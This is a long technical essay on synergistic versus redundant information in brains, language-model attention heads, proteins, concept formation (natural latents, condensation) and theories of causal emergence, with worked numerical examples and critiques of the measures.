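Researchers who study whole brains can't build every combination, so they look for synergy in ongoing activity. In 2022, Andrea Luppi and colleagues divided the brain into regions and examined how much information each pair's present activity carries about its future activity. They divided this information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, as in partial information decomposition. Their measures of redundancy and synergy count only the redundancy and synergy that persist from one moment to the next. They averaged each measure over all the pairs that include a region, then ranked the regions on each. Comparing a region's two ranks shows whether its interactions are mainly redundant or mainly synergistic.

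According to *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results and adapts the method, redundancy dominated in the brain regions that handle sensation and movement. Synergy dominated in the default mode and executive control networks, which are associated with complex thought and have expanded most in human evolution. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* adds that the proportion of synergistic interactions was significantly higher in humans than in macaques, while the proportion of redundant ones was about the same.

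Luppi's method considers two regions at a time, so it can't detect a dependence that appears only among three or more. Thomas Varley and colleagues (2023) used the O-information to search for larger groups. They found synergistic groups throughout the human cortex, and the most synergistic typically had about ten regions drawn from several of the brain's standard networks. These groups don't appear in the usual maps of brain connectivity, which link regions whose activity is correlated.

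Synergy measured in brain scans doesn't imply that the cortex is full of XORs. Studies of these scans usually calculate entropies as if the signals were jointly Gaussian, and a joint Gaussian can be synergistic but can't contain an XOR. For example, let two signals be independent with equal variance, and let a third be their sum plus independent noise of the same variance. The O-information is then −0.21 bits, so synergy outweighs redundancy. Yet the third signal has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the others, and the pairwise correlations fully determine how the three signals depend on one another. A map that draws each link separately may miss this synergy, but it can be calculated from the correlations taken together. A Gaussian calculation would miss any true XOR in the data, however strong.

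### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied Luppi's method to language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used attention heads in place of brain regions, except in the DeepSeek model, where they used "experts", which are subnetworks that the model switches on as needed. They gave each model prompts on six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to imagining underwater humans, and had it write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, they recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number.

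Heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mainly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. In Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so it isn't simply a result of the architecture.

They then tested what the core does:

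- Removal: they switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions of the next token more than switching off heads in random order.
- Noise: they added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell much further than when they added it to random heads. Noise in the redundant heads did the least damage.
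- Further training: they trained only half the heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half gave the best results. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments show that the heads with high synergy ranks matter to the models. Whether they matter because of synergy is less clear. The random heads came from the whole network, so the comparison doesn't separate synergy from position, and the middle layers might be important for other reasons. (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention studies that removed middle layers with little loss, and suggest that those studies used tasks too easy to need them.)

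The measure also has a problem because it builds on Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, which can count unrelated information from two sources as shared. For example, suppose two unrelated units each keep a random bit unchanged from one step to the next. Their present states together provide 2 bits of information about their future states, one from each unit. If we set the information that is redundant at both steps to zero, as seems right for unrelated units, the equations yield 2 bits of persistent synergy, and the remaining amounts, some of them negative, cancel out. In principle, then, a head could rank as highly synergistic because its activity is steady and unrelated to that of the other heads. Training could produce such heads, so their absence from untrained networks doesn't rule this out. Pairing each head's activity with another head's activity from a different response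 would be a useful check, since it would destroy any real joint information.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) treats the core as established and reports that in image generators, synergy between the parts of a prompt correlates with how well the model combines them in one picture. It acknowledges that a full decomposition over all of a model's units is intractable, which is why researchers work with pairs. Studies of language models have therefore measured synergy between pairs of heads, and have not estimated how much information is spread over ten or a hundred.

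*Beyond Tokens* (2026) trained networks on proteins and compared the interactions in their predictions with those in experimental data. Over 20 training runs, the networks recovered first- and second-order effects well, third-order effects less well, and fourth-order effects poorly and inconsistently. A design meant to represent interactions explicitly did not significantly improve the results at the higher orders. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) cites a finding by Rende and colleagues that transformers learn low-order dependencies before high-order ones, but it also cites work that recovered high-order interactions from ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. High-order interactions are the hardest to learn, so a network's failure to represent them is poor evidence that they are missing from the protein.

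### Why the figures are hard to compare

The results for different systems are not shares of the same thing.

| System | Quantity that researchers divide up | What counts as joint |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal cells | Total correlation among the cells | Whatever the pairs leave unexplained |
| Proteins | Variance in function | Effects of three or more sites together |
| Pairs of brain regions or attention heads | What two units reveal about their own future | What neither unit reveals alone |

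If a protein's function depended on the XOR of two sites, Park and colleagues would count that as a pairwise effect, even though neither site alone would reveal anything about the function. In one of their datasets, on a fluorescent protein, pairwise interactions account for 38% of the variance. Their results are evidence that synergy in proteins rarely extends beyond two sites, but are compatible with a lot of synergy between pairs of sites.

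How much of a system's structure counts as high-order can depend on the measure. Suppose each of ten variables has two digits. The first digits are copies of one coin flip, and the second digits form an even-parity string. The copies contribute 9 bits to the total correlation and the parity contributes 1, so pairs account for 90% of it, the same figure as in the retina. But the parity contributes 9 of the 10 bits of dual total correlation, which makes the system 90% high-order by that measure. The O-information is 0. The retinal result therefore doesn't prove that there is little high-order structure, because total correlation gives little weight to a long parity.

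Net measures are also biased toward redundancy when there are many sources. The redundancy–synergy index, a common net measure, adds up the information each source provides about a target and subtracts the information all the sources provide together. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, show that this sum counts a piece of information once for every source that provides it. If ten sources each provide the same bit, that bit adds 9 to the index, while a synergistic bit subtracts only 1. A system with one such copied bit and eight synergistic bits would still score as redundant.

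Gutknecht and colleagues propose two averages that don't depend on anyone's definition of redundancy or synergy. For parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a target T:

- Degree of redundancy: Σ I(Xᵢ; T) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; T). This is the average number of single parts that reveal a piece of the information.
- Degree of vulnerability: Σ I(Xᵢ; T | X₋ᵢ) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; T). This is the average number of parts whose loss would make a piece of the information unavailable.

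| How n parts carry a bit T | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | n | 0 |
| Secret sharing with a threshold from 2 to n − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | n |

The two averages correspond closely to strong and weak redundancy, and they distinguish secret sharing from parity, which a single net figure might not. They also take little computation for large systems, although the entropies are difficult to estimate.

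That difficulty is serious, because small samples create apparent high-order structure. Ten independent fair bits have a total correlation of 0, but chance irregularities in 10,000 samples produce an estimate of about 0.07 bits. Pairs account for only about 0.003 bits of this, so nearly all of it looks high-order. The estimated O-information is about −0.2 bits, which looks like synergy. Researchers can correct for this bias or compare their results with shuffled data, but the number of possible patterns doubles with each added variable. For all 40 salamander cells, recording as many windows as there are patterns would take about 700 years.

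Coarse recordings can remove synergy as well. Suppose three brain regions each contain a million neurons, and the first neurons of the three regions form an XOR system, as do the second neurons, and so on. Together, the neurons have a million bits of synergy. But a scanner that records only each region's average activity would show three nearly independent Gaussian signals. Coarse recordings can also create synergy, for example when an observer of binary addition can't see the carry.

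Long parities are especially easy to miss when some parts are unrecorded. If an experimenter records a random half of the cells in a patch of tissue, the chance of including all of a particular ten-cell parity group is about one in a thousand. The other recordings would show no trace of the group, even with unlimited data. Existing measurements therefore constrain the amount of joint information among two, three or four recorded parts much more tightly than the amount among many.

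## Do ordinary concepts such as "dog" depend on joint information?

Measurements can't yet show how much joint information large groups of parts carry, but Thane Ruthenis argues that many familiar concepts depend on it. Ruthenis had asked Wentworth how a theory centred on redundancy would handle synergy, and later proposed an answer in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*.

Ruthenis gives three main examples. The first is a dog, viewed as a collection of atoms. An atom in a given state could just as well belong to a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is not redundant across the atoms. The second is a nanomachine designed atom by atom. The position of one appendage may be compatible with both extracting resources and travelling quickly, so even a large part may not reveal what the machine is doing. The third is a set of programs that compute the same function with different algorithms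 and in different languages. They share the function, but it depends on how the instructions are arranged, and hardly any single instruction reveals it.

Wentworth conceded that strong redundancy is too strict for concepts such as "dog" and weak redundancy too lenient, which led him to the 2% condition. But this doesn't establish that these concepts are synergistic. Each part can carry very little information about a concept even when the concept can be inferred by adding up many weak clues, just as the bias of a die can be estimated from many rolls.

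### Weak clues in unequal amounts

Recognizing a dog is mostly a matter of combining weak clues. Ruthenis acknowledged that a small region of space carries a little information about which animal occupies it. Suppose a scan divides a fixed volume into tiny cubes, and a cube near the edge contains flesh 30% of the time if the animal is an elephant and 5% of the time if it is a dog. If the two animals are equally likely, that cube gives about 0.09 bits, and an observer can add up the evidence from many cubes.

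Some parts of a dog give much more information than that. Ruthenis points out that a head, a paw, a heart or a strand of DNA would each be enough to identify the dog. A cell weighs about a nanogram, or one part in 30 trillion of a 30-kilogram dog, and nearly every cell with a nucleus contains the whole genome. If the parts are these cells instead of atoms, "dog" satisfies strong redundancy about as well as temperature does.

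"Dog" isn't a natural latent over the cells, because it fails mediation. Two cells from the same dog share that dog's entire genome, so they remain strongly dependent when only the species is known. The genome is a much better candidate, and the species is a function of it, which is all the Redundant Information Hypothesis requires of a natural concept.

Ruthenis concedes that animals are a poor example because their DNA is everywhere, and suggests a complex robot instead. An observer could probably identify the type of robot from a piece of its memory, but perhaps not from a random piece of an arm. How much the observer needs to sample also depends on how the sample is spread out. Consecutive letters reveal more about a book's topic than the same number of letters picked at random from the whole book. For the nanomachine, a scattered sample may be more informative, since three atoms from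 different modules could determine its state when a whole appendage doesn't.

This is a good objection to the 2% condition, because no single percentage suits all these cases, but it mostly shows that clues are unevenly distributed. The nanomachine is the most likely of the three to involve real synergy, because its designer could make it travel when two appendages match and dig when they differ. Even then, whatever coordinates the appendages would probably need to store the machine's state, and an observer could read that stored state.

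### Programs and lists of requirements

What a program does can depend on joint information about its instructions or on many weak clues from individual ones. Suppose a program has ten instructions, each chosen by a coin flip, that act in turn on a number x. If the options are "change the sign" and "do nothing", the result is x or −x, depending on the parity of the sign changes, and reading nine of the instructions gives no information about which. If the options are "double" and "add 1", the result is 2ᵏx plus a constant, where k is the number of doublings. Each instruction is then a weak clue to k, giving about 0.08 bits on its own.

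Ruthenis argues that a program's operations must all be in the right places for it to work. This requirement is stricter than a vote, but it isn't parity. Suppose a program of 100 instructions is equally likely to be correct or to have a mistake in exactly one of them, chosen at random. The table shows how much an observer learns, on average, about whether the program is correct.

| Instructions checked | Information if all must be right (bits) | Information if a parity decides (bits) |
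|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

The same distinction matters for a second argument about dogs, in which Ruthenis separates "this specific dog", recognisable from any of several features, from "the concept of a dog". A dog's head isn't enough to establish that something is a dog, since it might be part of a statue or an artificial chimera. In a world with all sorts of strange objects, the concept is a nearly exhaustive list of a dog's properties, and Ruthenis treats the concept as synergistic over the features. The features become redundant only for someone who already knows that the object is an ordinary animal.

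A small example shows when this is right. Let an object have a head and DNA, each of which comes from either a dog or a cat, and call the object ordinary if the two match. If mismatched objects are as common as matched ones, the head reveals nothing about the DNA. Learning that the object is ordinary then makes each determine the other, as learning the XOR of two coin flips does. But if only one object in twenty is mismatched, the head already gives 0.71 bits about the DNA, and learning that the object is ordinary raises this to 1 bit. Real animals are mismatched far less often than that, so for actual dogs most of the redundancy is present before we learn that the object is ordinary.

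### Shapes on a grid

Ruthenis's clearest proposed example of synergy uses pictures on a 100-by-100 grid. In every picture, eight adjacent cells are lit, anywhere on the grid, and the rest are dark. The shape the lit cells form is supposed to be synergistic because it reveals almost nothing about any particular set of cells, given that the number of lit cells never changes.

For single cells, this is correct. If we join opposite edges of the grid so that all positions are alike, each cell is lit 8 times in 10,000, whatever the shape. But pairs of cells do carry information about the shape. Suppose it is either a horizontal line of eight cells or a block two cells high and four wide. A cell and the one above it are never both lit for the line, but they are both lit 4 times in 10,000 for the block. Each such pair carries only about 0.0003 bits about the shape, because both cells are usually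 dark, but the grid has 10,000 of these pairs.

A larger sample is often enough to identify the shape. Lit cells in two different rows rule out the line, and lit cells more than three columns apart rule out the block. An observer who sees a random half of the grid is therefore certain of the shape at least 88% of the time if it is a block and at least 81% if it is a line.

The constant number of lit cells counts against the example. Because eight cells are always lit, any 9,999 cells determine the remaining one and therefore the shape, so the shape is exactly weakly redundant. Under Ruthenis's definition, a synergistic variable must reveal nothing about any 9,999 of the cells. It then can't reveal anything about the whole grid either, which means the grid has no synergistic information.

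So the shape is a high-level feature that no single cell reveals, but it is far from parity. This seems typical of the examples. They show convincingly that strong redundancy over the smallest parts is the wrong test for everyday concepts, but only a few specially designed cases require strict synergy.

### A synergistic variable for every subset

Ruthenis nonetheless wants a theory that can handle both kinds of information, and starts with a procedure for redundancy alone. For every set of products in a toy store, the procedure would extract the information they all share, then remove anything that a larger set also shares. This leaves a hierarchy of factors, with "product" at the top, "toy" below it, and "car" and "construction toy" below that. A LEGO car inherits from both "car" and "construction toy". The individual factors may mean little by themselves. The "toy" factor, for example,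 is only the correction that turns a general product into a toy.

The procedure includes synergy by adding the synergistic variable of every subset to the pool before checking for redundancy. On this view, "dog" is a natural latent over certain synergistic variables, such as the shape of the skull, the sound of the bark and the sequence of the DNA.

Ruthenis also claims that every abstraction is redundant across the objects it covers and synergistic within each one. The argument is that if a part were unnecessary for computing the abstraction, we wouldn't count it as part of the object, just as we don't count nearby rocks as part of a dog. But this shows at most that every part contributes something. In an election, every vote can matter even though each one alone is a weak clue to the result. Ruthenis recognises that parts might contribute separately in this way, but rejects the possibility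 mainly because it is less intuitive.

The procedure is meant to find the shortest description of a system, but XOR variables make its description longer than necessary. For two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂, the synergistic variable is their XOR. No two of these three variables share any information, so the procedure keeps all three and uses 3 bits to describe a system with 2 bits of entropy. With ten independent coin flips, every non-empty subset has its own parity, so the description grows to 1,023 bits, even though the flips are pure noise with 10 bits of entropy.

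If the XOR is part of the system, the synergistic variable that the procedure computes for each pair of bits is the third bit. The three bits together have no further synergistic variable, because any two determine the third. The procedure again produces three factors of 1 bit each, for a system with an entropy of 2 bits.

Ruthenis regards the double counting as a serious but probably solvable problem. Partial information decomposition avoids it by subtracting amounts of information without constructing variables, but a hierarchy of concepts needs the variables. One tentative suggestion is that synergistic information describes the probability distribution, not a particular sample from it. "This system obeys Newton's laws" would then be a fact about which model applies. Treating the model as uncertain too would increase the total entropy, so the extra bits might not be double counting. Ruthenis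 warns that the idea is recent and may be flawed. It seems more promising for Newton's laws than for ten coin flips, which have only one model and 1,013 excess bits.

A commenter proposes causal links instead. If X₃ is an effect of X₁ and X₂, a model can store the two causes in 2 bits and compute the effect from them. This works well for a logic gate, whose wiring shows which bit is the output. The distribution alone doesn't identify the output, because each of the three bits is the XOR of the other two.

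Checking every subset of the pool for redundancy would also take an enormous amount of computation. Starting with five variables, the pool contains up to 31 variables and has about 2 billion subsets. Starting with ten, it contains up to 1,023 variables and has about 10³⁰⁸ subsets. Any practical version would need some way to guess which groups are worth examining, and Ruthenis leaves this open.

### Redundancy over chosen groups of parts

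Another commenter on Ruthenis's post suggests doing without synergistic variables. Let α be a collection of groups of parts, which may overlap. A latent Λ is redundant over α if every group in it determines Λ:

H(Λ | X_S) ≤ ε for every group S in α

In strong redundancy each group is a single part, and in weak redundancy each group contains all the parts but one. For a dog, α could include groups such as the atoms of the head, the atoms of a paw, or the atoms of any one cell nucleus. This accounts for the uneven distribution of clues, since the groups can be any size and their atoms can be close together or far apart.

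For two independent coin flips with their XOR as the latent, α can contain only one group, the pair of flips. A single group provides no redundancy, so nothing distinguishes the XOR. If the XOR is included as a third part, it is redundant over two groups, the XOR bit alone and the other two bits together. The complete string is redundant over all three pairs, which is again weak redundancy.

This version gives better answers for XOR than Ruthenis's, and it never produces more bits than the system has. Its weakness is that someone has to choose α. Every function of the parts is redundant over some collection, even if that collection contains only the group of all the parts. If we define α as all the groups from which one can recognise a dog, the definition is circular, because it relies on the concept it is meant to explain.

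In a fuller version of the proposal, the groups should be numerous and small, and the latent should also satisfy mediation. One would keep any latent unless another does better on every criterion. These latents could join the pool of parts, so that later ones build on them, as "dog" might build on "skull". This removes the circularity, but doesn't settle how to weigh having more groups against having smaller ones.

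The search also takes a lot of computation, though less than Ruthenis's. If we ignore groups that contain a smaller group in the same collection, there are 7,579 possible collections for five parts, almost 8 million for six and 2.4 trillion for seven. Ruthenis thought this approach might be more correct than the original, and suggested looking for natural latents at several levels of coarseness, then removing from each level whatever the finer levels already contain.

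### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation selects latents by how efficiently they answer questions about the data. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The less text the clerk fetches in total, the more efficient the notebooks are, but the total can never be less than the entropy of the answers. Condensation is perfect if the total equals this entropy for every possible set of questions.

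*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes a simple case in which one coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and three more flips each select a word from that topic (cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools). If each word has its own notebook, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits, although their joint entropy is 3 bits, because both notebooks include the topic. Storing the topic once, in a notebook labeled for all three words, avoids this repetition for every question.

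For two independent coin flips, the theory stores each flip separately, which is already perfect, so there is no reason to add their XOR. But if people may also ask for the XOR, it becomes a third variable, and no perfect arrangement exists. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation* that in a perfect condensation, each variable that a latent helps to answer must determine that latent on its own. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a latent they share must be constant. That leaves only a separate latent for each bit. These latents would have to be independent, but the three bits together are not, because any two determine the third.

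The table gives the cost in bits of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit stored separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ in one notebook, labelled for all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ labelled for 1 and 3, X₂ labelled for 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two of these arrangements waste 1 bit on a single set of questions, and provably no arrangement does better overall. Let w be the total waste on the three single-bit questions, which then take 3 + w bits together. Any two bits have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so the overlap between the notebooks used for two single-bit questions can't exceed the waste on those two questions. The overlaps for the three pairs therefore add up to at most 2w. Asking all three questions at once saves at most this total, so it takes at least 3 + w −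 2w = 3 − w bits. That joint question needs only 2 bits, so it wastes at least 1 − w. The four questions together therefore waste at least w + (1 − w) = 1 bit.

Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, "not even approximately", because a quantity called interaction information can be negative. In the XOR system, it is −1 bit. The notebook sizes that would let us answer every question by reading the minimum number of bits are 1 bit for each notebook shared by two variables and −1 bit for the notebook shared by all three.

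A commenter on Ruthenis's post recommended ignoring synergy, as condensation does, and accepting a result the commenter described as approximate. Whether that description is fair depends on how many bits the parity covers. For the XOR system, the wasted storage is large compared with the 2 bits of entropy. For an even-parity string of 1,000 bits, which has 999 bits of entropy, storing every bit separately wastes only 1 bit, and only when someone asks about the whole string. A constant latent leaves the same 1-bit shortfall under mediation.

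Gillen and Chiang prove that all the latents in an approximate condensation that help with more than one variable together form an approximate natural latent of the weak kind. In the table's third arrangement, these latents give the whole string. Gillen and Chiang also show how to build a condensation from any approximate natural latent of the strong kind.

Condensation is attractive mainly because of a theorem that people who condense the same data well enough will arrive at corresponding concepts. XOR weakens this guarantee. The third arrangement in the table treats X₃ as the combination of X₁ and X₂, which share no notebook. Two equally good arrangements treat X₁ or X₂ as the combination instead, and in one of them X₁ and X₂ do share a notebook.

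Condensation is no easier to compute than its rivals. The number of possible sets of labels doubles with each added variable, and Kirchner notes that Eisenstat's paper has no algorithm for finding good latents. Kirchner's own method takes candidate concepts from a language model's activations and labels each one with the words it correlates with. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, one version got 86% of the way to the ideal score. But a parity doesn't correlate with any single word, so this method would give it no labels.

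Perfect condensation also excludes weak clues, since no single roll of a die determines its bias. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement with "almost perfect" condensation, in which a latent need only be approximately recoverable from any sufficiently large set of the variables it contributes to. Eisenstat's example uses many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. Shamir's polynomial would also meet this weaker requirement, because any k shares determine it. A long parity string would meet it only if observers could be required to see all but one of its bits.

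Counting variables has the same problem as Wentworth's 2%. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture, where a hundred points close together reveal less about the shape of a large region than a hundred scattered ones. He therefore considers letting the theorist specify which sets of observations are good enough, such as those that come within a certain distance of every point in the region. He expects that many natural distributions, possibly including ordinary visual scenes, won't satisfy even this version. A branch is close enough in scale to its tree that an observer may need to see the branch to judge the tree's shape. The theory also doesn't determine which sets are good enough, though Eisenstat would like that choice to be approximately unique as well.

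## Do theories of emergence count joint information as higher-level?

In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Ruthenis originally asked Wentworth about "emergent" dynamics as well as synergistic information. The two are easy to connect, since people usually call a behaviour emergent when a whole system shows it and the separate parts do not. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) makes the connection precise with a theory of causal emergence, in which a feature of a whole system is emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does.

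### Predicting what no part predicts

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts now and X₁′, …, Xₙ′ the same parts at a later time. A feature V is something one can compute from the present parts, such as their average or parity, and V′ is its later value.

Rosas and colleagues call V causally emergent if it provides information about the later state that no single part provides, which they define using the unique information of partial information decomposition. V can meet this condition even though the parts together determine it, because the definition compares V with the parts one at a time. A stricter version, emergence of order k, requires that no group of k or fewer parts provides that information either.

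They prove that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts have synergistic information about the system's own future. They also prove that V is never emergent if it can be computed from a single part. A latent that satisfies strong redundancy exactly is therefore never emergent over the same parts.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues is a string of random bits that changes at each step to a randomly chosen string with the same parity. The complete string doesn't help predict the future value of any single bit, but it does predict the parity of the next string. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, and they describe such a feature as "a sort of statistical ghost" because it lasts without any visible effect on an individual part.

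In another example, the present parity determines the next value of one particular bit, while the other bits are random. They call this downward causation because a property of the whole fixes the state of a part.

### The practical criterion

Applying the full definition requires the joint distribution of all the parts, which is out of reach for large systems. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a score that involves only two variables at a time:

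Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′)

Ψ is the information that a feature V provides about its own future, minus the sum of the information that each part of the system provides about that future. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent.

For conserved parity, V determines V′ and single bits give no information about it, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = +1 bit. (If the parity survives each step with 90% probability, Ψ is 0.53 bits.) Suppose instead that three parts hold copies of one random bit that never changes, and V is that bit. Each part determines V′, so Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2 bits. The score therefore favours synergistic structure, which redundancy tests miss, and can fail to detect the redundant structure that those tests find.

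The table also includes two larger systems, each with 1,001 parts. In the first, a hidden bit never changes, and every part is redrawn at each step, matching the bit only 55% of the time. In the second, the parts are coins, each set to heads or tails at random and then left untouched.

| System | Feature | I(V; V′) | Sum over the parts | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits with conserved parity | Parity | 1 | 0 | +1 |
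| Three copies of a lasting bit | That bit | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Weak clues to a lasting bit | Majority | 0.98 | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Untouched coins | Parity | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Untouched coins | Majority | 1 | 0.46 | +0.54 |

The untouched coins are a difficult case for the theory. Each coin fully predicts its own future and is independent of the others, so the whole seems to be the sum of its parts. Yet the parity of any two or more coins scores +1, so under the theory even ten coins have 1,013 emergent parities.

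The problem is in the definition as well as the score. The proof that a positive score guarantees emergence assumes that the parts never have more synergistic information about a function of the later state than about the later state itself. Two untouched coins have 1 bit of synergistic information about their later XOR, so under this assumption they must also have at least 1 bit about their later state. The identity property that Harder, Salge and Polani proposed implies that they have none, so anyone who accepts that property has to give up the guarantee.

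### Negative scores and how to correct them

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary. In the example of downward causation, the present parity determines a future bit but reveals nothing about the future parity, so Ψ is 0. (Rosas and colleagues have a separate score for effects on single parts.)

Redundancy can also hide emergence. Suppose each of three parts has two digits. The first digits are copies of a lasting bit, and the second digits change at random but conserve their parity. If V consists of the copied bit and the parity, it has 2 bits of information about its own future, while each part has 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. The parity is still emergent, and Ψ would be +1 if V were the parity alone.

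The sum subtracts the copied bit three times when once would be enough. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the extra counts back. The first correction is (n − 1) × R, where R is the information about V′ that all the parts have in common. Here R is 1 bit, so the score rises from −1 to +1. For the three copies on their own, it rises from −2 to 0. Further corrections account for information common to smaller groups but take more computation.

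Sas and colleagues tried this on a simulation of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as the feature. When the birds don't avoid one another, they circle in a rigid formation, and you can tell a lot about the whole flock's movement from each bird's. Ψ averaged −1.39 for these flocks, and the first correction raised it to 0.66. For looser flocks, the correction raised it only from 0.63 to 0.78. For six groups of ten real fish in a shallow tank, it raised Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98, which fits the impression that a school of fish moves as a unit.

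But the correction changes what the score measures. For R, Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one part has about V′, without checking whether the parts have the same information. With that choice, applying every correction reduces the score to:

I(V; V′) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ; V′)

With the full correction, a feature counts as emergent whenever it predicts itself better than any single part predicts it. Conserved parity still scores +1, but the majority of the weak clues rises from −6.2 to +0.98. So the score hardly distinguishes a parity, which can be read only from the complete set of parts, from an average, which any large sample reveals. It also ranked the rigid flocks above the looser ones, which Sas and colleagues had not expected.

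### Is conserved parity like energy?

The conserved-parity system also helps settle an unresolved dispute in the thread under *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* The commenter who imagined laws of physics that always flip an even number of coins argued that the conserved parity isn't a natural latent. Another replied that after enough time the coins are equally likely to be in any arrangement with the original parity, so parity plays the same role as energy does for a gas.

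The two commenters were dividing the system into different parts. If the parts are the coins at one time, the first commenter is right, since parity then fails both conditions as badly as a one-bit latent can. If the parts are complete arrangements at different times, the second commenter can be right too. In the version Rosas and colleagues describe, the next arrangement is drawn uniformly from those with the same parity. Each arrangement determines the parity, and once we know the parity, knowing one arrangement doesn't help us predict the next. Parity is therefore an exact natural latent between successive arrangements. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any latent that fully explains the dependence between successive arrangements must determine the parity.

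The commenter's coins behave differently over short times, because the proposed law makes small changes more likely and turns over only about a third of the coins at each step. With 1,000 coins, successive arrangements share about 82 bits of information besides the parity, so mediation fails. This falls to 8.9 bits for arrangements two steps apart, 1.0 bit for three steps and 0.01 bits for five. Energy has the same limitation, since two snapshots of a gas taken in quick succession share much more than their energy.

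| Feature | Natural latent among parts at one time? | Natural latent between complete states far apart in time? | Positive Ψ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved parity of random bits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy of a gas, divided into large chunks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity of untouched coins | No | No | Yes |

Parity therefore resembles energy across time but not across space. It is also more fragile than energy, since one stray bit flip reverses it, while a small heat leak changes the energy only slightly.

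The untouched coins show an advantage of looking for natural latents across time. Every coin is the same in the earlier and later states, so the parity alone leaves nearly all of the dependence between the two states unexplained. It therefore fails mediation, even though its Ψ is as high as possible.

Rosas and colleagues stress that emergence is always relative to a division into parts. The energy of a gas isn't emergent over large chunks, because you can infer it from any chunk, but it is emergent over single atoms. They also warn that applying their theory to systems in equilibrium may not be straightforward. Research on natural latents also depends on the choice of parts, but the two lines of work have developed largely separately and still mostly leave comparisons like the one in the table to the reader.

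### Where information goes

Partial information decomposition can show that the parts have synergistic information about the future, but not what form that information takes in the future. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) introduced integrated information decomposition, which classifies the information's form in both the present and the future. With two parts, information in the present can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can take any of the same four forms in the future, so the decomposition gives 16 amounts.

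Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, illustrate the scheme with three systems of two random bits.

| What happens next | Form now | Form later |
|---|---|---|
| The second bit takes the first bit's value, and the first becomes random | Unique to the first | Unique to the second |
| The first bit becomes the XOR of both, and the second becomes random | Synergistic | Unique to the first |
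| Both bits change at random but conserve their parity | Synergistic | Synergistic |

An older measure of how well a system integrates information takes what the whole state reveals about the whole future and subtracts what each part reveals about its own future. It gives 0 for two untouched coins, which seems right, but it gives 1 bit for all three systems even though different things happen in them. Two other standard measures miss the third system because they are zero when only the parity lasts. One is how well a part predicts its own future, and the other is transfer entropy, which is how much one part improves the prediction of another.

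The older measure has the same problem with redundancy as Ψ. For two copies of a lasting bit, it gives 1 − 2 = −1, which would mean the system is negatively integrated. Mediano and colleagues add back the information that is redundant at both times, which raises the value to 0.

The finer accounting can change how we interpret real data. Breathing is known to help predict the heart's rhythm, and transfer entropy confirms this in recordings of 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Mediano and colleagues found that most of the effect came from information that breath and heartbeat carried jointly and that later appeared in the heartbeat alone. The amount that simply moved from breath to heart didn't differ significantly from the amount that moved the other way.

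The 16 amounts depend on how redundancy is defined, as in the original scheme. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a definition to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend checking that results hold under several definitions. Across 1,053 datasets, values of the corrected integration measure under two definitions had a rank correlation of 0.95. This agreement is reassuring for typical data, but it can't show which definition is right when they disagree.

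### Emergence in practice

Rosas and colleagues applied Ψ to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, known as particles, keep their form as they move. The researchers set two particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, varied their types and positions, and ran the game for 1,000 steps. The feature they tested was which types of particle were present. It carried 0.99 bits of information about its later value, and Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the particles count as emergent.

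This is probably closer to a set of weak clues than to a parity. The particles can be in many positions, so one cell reveals little about their type, as with Ruthenis's shapes on a grid. But a small patch of cells can reveal a whole particle.

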